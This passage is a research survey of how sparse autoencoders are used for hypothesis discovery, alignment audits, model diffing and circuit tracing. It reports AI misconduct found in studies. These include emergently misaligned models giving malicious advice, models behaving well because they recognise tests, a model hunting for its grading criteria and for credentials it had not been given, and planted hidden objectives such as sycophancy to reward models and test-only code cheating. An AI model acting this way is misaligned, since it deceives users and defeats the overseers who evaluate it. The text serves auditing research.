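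Peng and colleagues base their defence of SAEs on the difference between tasks where the concept is an input and tasks where it is the output. In the main negative results, the researcher specifies the concept in advance, as in detecting basketball players, making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, or making it forget hazardous biology. In the successes they cite, the task is to find the concept. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if it is familiar. For example, a researcher who understands surprise may not know that it predicts clicks.

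Linear probes and prompting are arguably strong alternatives to SAEs when the concept is already known, but less suited to producing a list of concepts to choose from.

They also argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. If a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who got the idea from that latent can still have a language model mark every headline about protests, then compare how often people clicked on those headlines and on the others.

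Their two main examples are finding concepts that predict an outcome and tracing how a model computes an answer, such as how it plans a rhyme. Researchers have compared sparse autoencoders directly with other methods on the first task.

### From texts to tested hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that takes texts with a known outcome and proposes concepts that predict it. The procedure, including the final test, has four steps:

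1. An embedding model turns each text into one vector of 1,536 numbers, and a TopK SAE learns to rebuild these vectors. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already applied SAEs to embeddings of scientific abstracts.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents. Its L1 penalty is set so that exactly 20 latents keep a non-zero weight.
3. GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate a latent strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It writes three labels for each latent, and the researchers keep the one that best predicts the latent's activity.
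4. A cheaper language model reads the labels and marks which held-out texts fit them. A second regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome.

The last step does not use the SAE. It also protects against chance findings, which are likely when there are many candidates. Testing 4,096 irrelevant latents at the usual 5% level would produce about 205 false positives. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that researchers who generate hypotheses on a large scale should formally test them on the same scale.

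Movva and colleagues tried the method on pairs of Upworthy headlines (which one got more clicks), Yelp restaurant reviews (how many stars the reviewer gave) and speeches in the US Congress (which party the speaker belonged to). They compared it with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, NLParam trains a small neural network and has a language model label its neurons, and HypoGeniC shows a language model examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were statistically significant on held-out texts.

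| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Cost for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better overall, but its best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the whole experience, almost restate the rating.

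These methods differ in more than the SAE, so a fairer test of the SAE's contribution is to remove it and keep the other steps. The best of three such versions produced 30 significant hypotheses across the datasets, compared with 45 for the full method. The labels also fit less well without the SAE, with an average F1 of at most 0.64 instead of 0.84.

### What checking can repair

Suppose 10% of headlines mention surprise, and these win 60% of their comparisons while other headlines win 50%. A latent fires on only 30% of the surprise headlines and on no others. If the surprise headlines it misses are like those it catches, the win rate is 60% when the latent fires and 50.7% when it does not. The measured effect is 9.3 percentage points instead of 10, so poor recall barely reduces it, although it leaves fewer examples to measure. Labelling every headline for surprise recovers the full effect.

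Poor precision does more damage. If the latent fires on 10% of headlines and only 30% of those mention surprise, the apparent effect falls to about 2 points. Researchers can check the leads that the method proposes and reject false ones, but the regression may miss this latent, in which case nobody will test the concept.

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far a latent can mislead in this way. Let S be the absolute difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, for outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

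|S(concept) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

where m is the lower of the latent's precision and recall, and q is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent is silent, whichever is smaller. If m is 0.84 and q is 0.9, the two effects can differ by as much as 0.18. All but one of the significant effects on headlines were smaller than that, so a good label does not make the held-out test unnecessary.

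An experiment with known answers gives some idea of how much HypotheSAEs misses. The researchers marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of 15 topics, and asked each method to recover the topics. HypotheSAEs did best, but its average F1 was only 0.47. In an easier version with five topics, it found two exactly and described the others too narrowly or too broadly. For example, it described roads in the northeastern United States as New York State routes.

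A real effect can also cancel out in the full dataset if, for example, humour attracts readers to celebrity news but puts them off reports of disasters. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) therefore lets researchers account for background variables when they select latents, but they still have to know which variables to include.

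### What human feedback rewards

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used SAEs to find out which qualities people favour when they choose. They trained an SAE on the difference between the two answers' embeddings, labelled its latents, and discarded any label that did not predict its latent's activity on new pairs. They then estimated how each remaining latent affected an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

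The seven datasets often rewarded opposite behaviour. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes such datasets may therefore train a model on contradictory signals.

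To test the LMArena finding, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal latent. They then trained reward models, which predict people's preferences, on the original and the corrected data. The correction raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no measurable loss in other abilities. This is strong evidence that the problem found using the latent was real. The correction required good precision among the latent's strongest activations, but it did not require the latent to activate on every unsafe choice.

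An ordinary reward model did better than guessing, and the latents captured about two thirds of that improvement. Some of the information needed for the rest was already missing from the embeddings, and the SAE lost more. A list of the preferences the SAE finds is therefore incomplete.

### Comparing what models write

An SAE can also analyse text written by a model other than the one it was trained on. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each latent's highest value in each document. To compare two collections, they looked for latents that fired in many more documents from one collection than from the other. They relabelled the top latents, summarised them as hypotheses, and had a language model check every answer for the property each hypothesis proposed.

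In a comparison using 1,000 prompts, Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. The differences found with the SAE were larger on average than those found by language models reading the answers directly, and finding them cost between an eighth and a half as much.

They also hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary documents. The SAE method found these combinations. A language model that read the documents found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the documents.

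One of their discoveries led to a prediction about a model's behaviour. In training data for Tulu 3, an open model, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for hope in the answer. Those answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and used it on new prompts, even for some coding problems with several parts and a named character. A similar Llama model never used it.

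### Finding faults in a dataset

Smith and colleagues made a similar discovery while preparing their study of harmful intent. One of the latents that best separated harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The team was not sure it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues found two comparable faults and then checked whether simpler methods could expose them:

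- In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for bad grammar often fired on sentences labelled as correct. Many of these were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models, voting on 1,000 sentences, disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression on the raw activations also exposed wrong labels.
- In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often in a space. Logistic regression revealed the same fault when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

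The single latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled CoLA sentences. But the two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

These results show that such faults can be found without an SAE. They are weaker evidence that researchers without an SAE would have found them, because Kantamneni and colleagues noticed both faults through latents and tried the baselines afterwards. A latent often comes with a label and examples, which make a strange pattern quick to notice. An SAE can also separate several faults that a linear probe would combine into one direction.

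### How well the distinction holds

SAEs have also done well at some tasks with known concepts, including removing objects from image generators and finding personal data in Rakuten's messages. Jiang and colleagues used them for search. The user describes a property, and the system ranks texts by the latents whose labels match it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE method returned one that repeated itself. Across six datasets, the SAE method generally matched or beat the other search methods. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs can work for known concepts and claim only that they are especially useful for unknown ones.

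The claim that other methods are worse at discovery is more likely to become outdated. Language models can read texts and propose concepts themselves, and the comparisons above used models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers who proposed the SAE methods also ran the comparisons, and Jiang and colleagues built their own baselines. A newer model with better instructions might do as well as an SAE. In the preference study, the SAE found LMArena's unsafe choices and a rival prompting method did not, but Movva and colleagues note that another group had found the same problem by prompting language models and clustering their output.

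The compute advantage may last longer. NLParam and HypoGeniC have a language model judge every training text for every hypothesis they consider. HypotheSAEs gets all its latents for a text in one step that takes little compute, and needs the language model only for the few latents it selects. Better language models would also improve the SAE method, which relies on them for labels and checks.

### Which flaws discovery tolerates

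Feature splitting mostly produces redundant hypotheses. Six of the 15 significant Yelp hypotheses were about bad service or badly behaved staff, which left less room for other concepts. Movva and colleagues suggest training SAEs of several sizes and selecting latents from all of them to get both general and specific concepts. This improved predictions on the headlines.

Differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds are also tolerable, because the held-out test does not depend on which SAE a hypothesis came from. Researchers can even train several SAEs and pool the hypotheses.

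Poor coverage of rare concepts is more serious. The SAEs for preference data had only 32 latents, of which about four were active on each pair, so the average latent fired on an eighth of the pairs. A preference that affects one pair in 10,000 is unlikely to get its own latent, however dangerous it is. Larger dictionaries can have gaps too. Jiang and colleagues had labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in Goodfire's SAE, and suggest that some were missing because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. If a safety team used this dictionary to compare two models and found no difference in harmful behaviour, that might be because the relevant latents had been removed.

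Misleading labels are harmless only if someone checks them. The mislabelled latent for Italy that Kantamneni and colleagues found would have produced a false hypothesis, but labelling the texts directly could have exposed it. Even an accurate label can suggest the wrong explanation. In one preference dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that these answers probably did worse because sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked.

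## Auditing a model for unwanted behaviour

In an alignment audit, people or AI agents look for unwanted behaviour or goals in a model, such as flattering users, cheating on tests or concealing information. The task resembles searching a dataset for unknown concepts, such as the reasons why people click on headlines. A list of those reasons is still useful if one is missing, but an auditor who overlooks a hidden goal may approve a dangerous model.

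### The steps of an audit

An audit with an SAE usually goes through five steps:

1. Choose two sets of activations to compare. They can come from suspect and ordinary prompts, or from the same prompts run through a model before and after some training.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between the two sets.
3. Read the texts on which the top latents fire most strongly, and list the tokens that their decoder directions promote.
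4. Form a hypothesis about the model.
5. Test the hypothesis with evidence other than the latent's label.

The last step can use the model's behaviour, its training data or an intervention. Jiang and colleagues used behaviour and training data to trace Tulu 3's habit of writing "I hope it is correct".

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about a latent. A label based only on selected examples is weak evidence of what the latent means, and a label that predicts the latent's activity on unseen texts is moderate evidence. A targeted edit that has the predicted effect is moderate evidence that the latent plays a causal role. Stronger evidence also rules out reconstruction error and other pathways through the model as explanations for the effect.

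### Persona latents

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used an SAE to look for its cause. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect. When GPT-4o was trained on bad car advice and then asked for quick ways to make money, it gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

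Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and came from a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and kept the 1,000 latents whose activation increased most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of these latents, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten latents stood out because amplifying them made the original model misaligned and suppressing them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

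The strongest of the ten latents fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that use role-play. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to do so too.

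Some evidence for this account does not depend on the SAE. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers. The model then sometimes described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy persona" or as a character other than ChatGPT.

The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the latent's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the same misalignment test but showed more deception elsewhere.

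In the study, the rise in the latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The researchers had selected the latent using many of the same models, which makes this result less impressive. The causal tests are more convincing, but no single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model. Amplifying the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. OpenAI's later post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation had fallen most. Several represented helpful assistants and were causally linked to aligned behaviour.

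Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this audit was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. To see how much depended on this knowledge, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts that revealed the misbehaviour. The toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor who read all 100 might have become suspicious, but the steering test still required a score for a particular kind of misbehaviour.

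### Latent attribution

The latents that change most during training may not be the ones that cause a behaviour. Training on medical conversations might strengthen a latent for medical vocabulary far more than a latent for recklessness. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank latents by an estimate of their causal effect. Their method also needs only one model, as long as that model misbehaves only some of the time.

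They take a prompt to which the model has given both a bad and a good answer. For each answer, they ask how much less likely it would become if the activation along a latent's decoder direction returned to its average value. Testing two million latents one by one would take too long, so they use the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the answer's loss changes as the activation h changes. A lower loss means that the answer is more likely. At each token of the prompt,

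attribution of latent i = −(g · dᵢ) × ((h − h̄) · dᵢ)

where h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. Suppose the activation along dᵢ is 3 and its average is 1. If the gradient along dᵢ is −0.2 for the bad answer, the attribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it is 0.1 for the good answer, the attribution is −0.2. The difference of 0.6 suggests that this direction favours the bad answer. Averaging over tokens and prompts reduces the noise.

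The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the current value and the average, so the latents it ranks highest are only candidates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the top 100 by steering with them. One case study used 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment, and the other used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both, the latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by activation difference, and more of them could steer the behaviour.

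In both case studies, the same latent had the largest effect of any tested. It promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable" and fires on heated political writing. Amplifying it in an aligned model increased misalignment by 53% in one study and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other. This supports a causal link between the latent and both behaviours, but not the earlier study's explanation, which singled out a toxic character. An auditor who stopped at the first latent with a strong effect and a plausible label might accept too simple an explanation.

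### Comparing models with a shared dictionary

An SAE trained on one model may fit another badly, especially after long training. A crosscoder, a variant of the SAE, learns one dictionary for two models. Each latent has a single activation value but a separate decoder vector for each model. If the older model's vector is close to zero in length, the latent seems to represent something only the newer model has.

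Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many such latents are artefacts of the L1 penalty. The penalty applies to a latent's value multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, which can produce artefacts in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in a chat model and 0.2 in the base model from which developers trained it. If the latent contributes an amount c to the base model's reconstruction, that part of the loss is

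(0.2 − c)² + λc

With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at c = 0, so the base direction disappears, while the chat model keeps a contribution of 0.75. The concept now looks new in the chat model, although it was already in the base model, and its contribution there becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The second is latent decoupling. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, one shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the L1 penalty, and so do two separate latents, one for each model. Because the penalty is the same either way, the crosscoder may represent one shared concept as two that each seem exclusive to one model.

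To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues measure how well each supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They fit the latent separately to the base model's reconstruction error, to detect shrinkage, and to its reconstruction, to detect decoupling. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only latents showed signs of at least one artefact. In a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty to cause shrinkage, most did not. Decoupling is also less likely with BatchTopK because it limits how many latents can be active, so a duplicate latent takes the place of a different one.

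They also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected latents that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, compared with 6% for the other half. But over whole answers, adding the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than adding all the latents together, so an auditor who inspects only the latents would miss much of what chat training changed.

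In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) modified the crosscoder to find more differences between unrelated models. Their version reserves some latents for each model and shares the rest. On artificial data with 102 concepts that each belonged to only one model, it found more of these concepts than two other crosscoder designs did, but usually with more false positives. They consider the extra false positives acceptable in an audit, since investigators can check and discard false leads.

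Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen latent switched the model's censorship of sensitive topics on and off. An ordinary crosscoder found only a broader version of that latent, which was less exclusive to Qwen.

The new design forces the reserved latents to have no direction in the other model, so their exclusivity is no longer evidence that the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to translate each latent's direction, and checked whether steering the other model with the translated direction had a similar effect. The reserved latents failed to transfer more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive latents, as expected if they are truly specific to one model.

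### Awareness of being tested

Developers now use these methods on models they intend to release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the report on abilities and safety tests that the company published with the model, contains a detailed audit of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

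The team trained an SAE on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through its later training, and checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions. They then compared an early version with the final one. On prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct, some of the largest increases in activation were in latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. The final version also said more often that it was being tested.

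To see whether this recognition affects behaviour, the team suppressed ten SAE latents and four directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table gives the results of three tests. Its last column is for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with nothing suppressed.

| Test | Answers that mention being tested | Misconduct, unedited | Misconduct after suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 |
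|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the artificial temptations, equally large edits along ten random latents caused no misconduct, so general damage from steering is unlikely to explain the misconduct seen when test recognition was suppressed. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it had also improved in other ways, since its misconduct rate stayed below the older model's even after suppression. The edit may have removed only part of the recognition, though, so the good behaviour could depend on recognition more than was measured.

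The team also checked whether the four latents that had risen during training predict behaviour in the unedited model. They sampled 1,000 answers from the earlier version and examined those that did not mention a test. In these, the latents distinguished misconduct from good behaviour only slightly better than chance, so recognising a test explains a small part of the variation between answers. The four prompt-based directions also reduced mentions of being tested, so the suppression experiment did not strictly need an SAE. The SAE's particular contribution was to show, without a list of concepts chosen beforehand, that suspicion of fakery had grown.

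### How system cards have used latents since

A latent's label can suggest the wrong explanation even when the latent responds to something real. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a test in which a calculation tool returned 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Latents for deception were active, which suggested that the model was lying. The team then traced how the model had produced the number and found that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output. The deception latents became active after the model had written the wrong report, and they seem to have responded to the discrepancy rather than to a plan to deceive.

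*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which an SAE helped confirm a finding. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one example, a latent for Russia began firing before anything in the message pointed directly to a Russian speaker. A language model trained to describe activations in words produced descriptions consistent with this. Investigators later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

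By April 2026, Anthropic was using latents for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress to search large numbers of transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It flagged a transcript if a latent's highest value was in the top 1% of a reference set. A language model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which Mythos Preview was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People read the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade its work.

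Such a search can work with low recall, since one flagged transcript can reveal a fault that affects many others. The filtering makes up for poor precision. The search does need coverage, because the team chose most of the concepts in advance.

Steering experiments on the same model showed that a latent's causal role can be hard to label. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Amplifying a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made this *less* likely, because the model more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the latent also made it less likely, because the model no longer considered the search and did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it. An auditor who tried only one strength could have misjudged the latent's role.

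The Mythos audit used SAEs, directions for emotions and character traits, and written descriptions of activations. Some of its clearest causal results came from the emotion and trait directions rather than the SAEs. Steering towards calm made the model take destructive actions more often, while steering towards caution or frustration made it deliberate more and take them less often.

### The hidden-objective game

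These audits started from a known or suspected problem. A harder test is to plant a problem in a model and ask people who do not know what it is to find it, as Samuel Marks and others did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about a nonexistent scientific paper. According to these documents, a team at Oxford had found 52 biases shared by all reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when this harmed the user. To succeed, an auditor had to discover this objective, not just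 the odd behaviours it caused.

Three of the four human teams found it. People who know the answer cannot play the game again, so Trenton Bricken and others later gave the task to AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating text. It may also have needed many examples of the concept to form a latent for it. An auditor of a real model might not have access to its training data, or might not know which part to include.

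Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the agent experiment with an SAE trained only on general text and compared it with a natural language autoencoder. This autoencoder consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. They are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate. The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers rely mainly on themes that recur across tokens.

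The SAE did not reliably help the agents, whether or not they could also search the training data. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal the idea that connects them. The natural language autoencoder revealed this idea even when the agents had no access to the training data. It had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the audited model, so it implicitly encoded information from the invented documents. Its creators also ran the comparison, and they changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model.

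Searching the training data was the simplest method, and it was also effective. Agents that could search only the first stage of the data often found the invented documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they expected the cause of the behaviour to be in the later stages and mostly searched there.

### Audits on many planted behaviours

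One planted objective is not enough to compare tools, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. The four versions of each behaviour combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

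An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table gives the share of successful runs for several tools, each used alongside ordinary conversation.

| Tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many examples from a second AI | 58.0% |
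| The model writes the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The agent fixes the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they did help in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards laws on AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent discovered it in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. With an SAE, the agent noticed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about these subjects, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with written descriptions of activations, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting techniques.

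Some failures came from the agent, not the SAE. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A human expert might have made better use of this clue.

The benchmark also used its SAE in a weaker way than the method that found the persona latents. The agent was given the latents that were most active on 50 general prompts, after a filter had removed incoherent groups, rather than the latents that had changed most from the original Llama model. The SAE was Goodfire's, and its labels may leave out some harmful concepts. The result is therefore fair evidence against giving an agent a list of active latents, but not against comparing two versions of a model.

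### How often an audit misses

A successful audit shows that a tool can find a certain kind of problem. The tool's miss rate is harder to establish, because nobody knows how many problems a released model has. Researchers can count misses only for planted behaviours, and the count depends heavily on the planting method. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over conversation alone.

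Even these rates may overstate success on real problems. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, whereas the effects of behaviour that develops over months of training may be more diffuse. The scoring is also generous, because an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

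Repeating an audit helps only if the misses are due to chance. If every run on the hardest group had an independent 22.2% chance of success, ten runs would find the behaviour at least once in 92% of cases. But some misses are systematic. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. None of the tools that inspect or edit activations helped to find it. Making the model write the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the model invented users from Anthropic. The SAE tool read activations from a fixed set of general prompts. If none of these prompts mentions the company, neither more runs with them nor a better dictionary would help to find the behaviour.

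## Explaining how a model computes an answer

An audit can show that a model behaves badly without explaining how the behaviour arises. To explain it, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that accounts for a particular output. This use of sparse autoencoders depends on faithfulness more than any other use does.

### Latents as nodes in a graph

Researchers usually present a circuit as a graph. Its nodes are latents at particular layers and tokens, and its edges show how strongly each node influences later ones.

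In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such graphs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons process each token separately. The researchers trained SAEs on the outputs of both components and on the running total of those outputs, called the residual stream. They treated both latents and reconstruction errors as parts of the model.

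The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The teacher", the model should prefer "is" to "are". To measure a node's influence, the experimenter runs the model on "The teacher" with that node set to the value it has on "The teachers", and records how much the model's preference for "are" changes.

Marks and colleagues estimated these changes from gradients, as in latent attribution. A single gradient can miss an effect. Suppose the score is m = ReLU(a − 1) and the edit raises a from 0 to 3. The score rises by 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Using the average gradient over ten points between 0 and 3 gives an estimate of about 2. Marks and colleagues kept the nodes and edges with the largest estimates.

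To check a circuit, they set all other nodes to their average values and calculated

share recovered = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every node is at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to recover half. But some of those nodes were reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector that nobody has interpreted. Without the errors in the residual stream, performance collapsed.

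The circuits that people can read are even smaller. Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows must agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the clause between the subject and its verb. This explanation makes sense, but the circuit recovered only 21% of the model's performance.

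### Removing a spurious cue from a classifier

A partial circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

They found a circuit of 67 latents for the classifier, read the texts that activated each one, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. Ideally, accuracy at predicting gender would be 50%, no better than guessing.

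| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons switched off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The method worked almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. The balanced test measures the classifier's behaviour directly, so the result holds even if the circuit is incomplete. But gender is an easy cue to recognise, and a person reading latents might overlook a subtler one.

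### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model computes the next state. That computation usually includes an MLP, whose neurons respond non-linearly, so one latent's effect on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem. It resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents can stand in for the neurons.

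Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active on a token. They use it to build an attribution graph for one prompt:

1. Run the model and record which latents are active.
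2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. Hold the attention patterns, which determine where each token takes information from, at their values for this prompt.
3. Calculate each edge by multiplying the earlier latent's value by the weight that connects it to the later one.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining latents and group those with similar roles.
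6. Edit the groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

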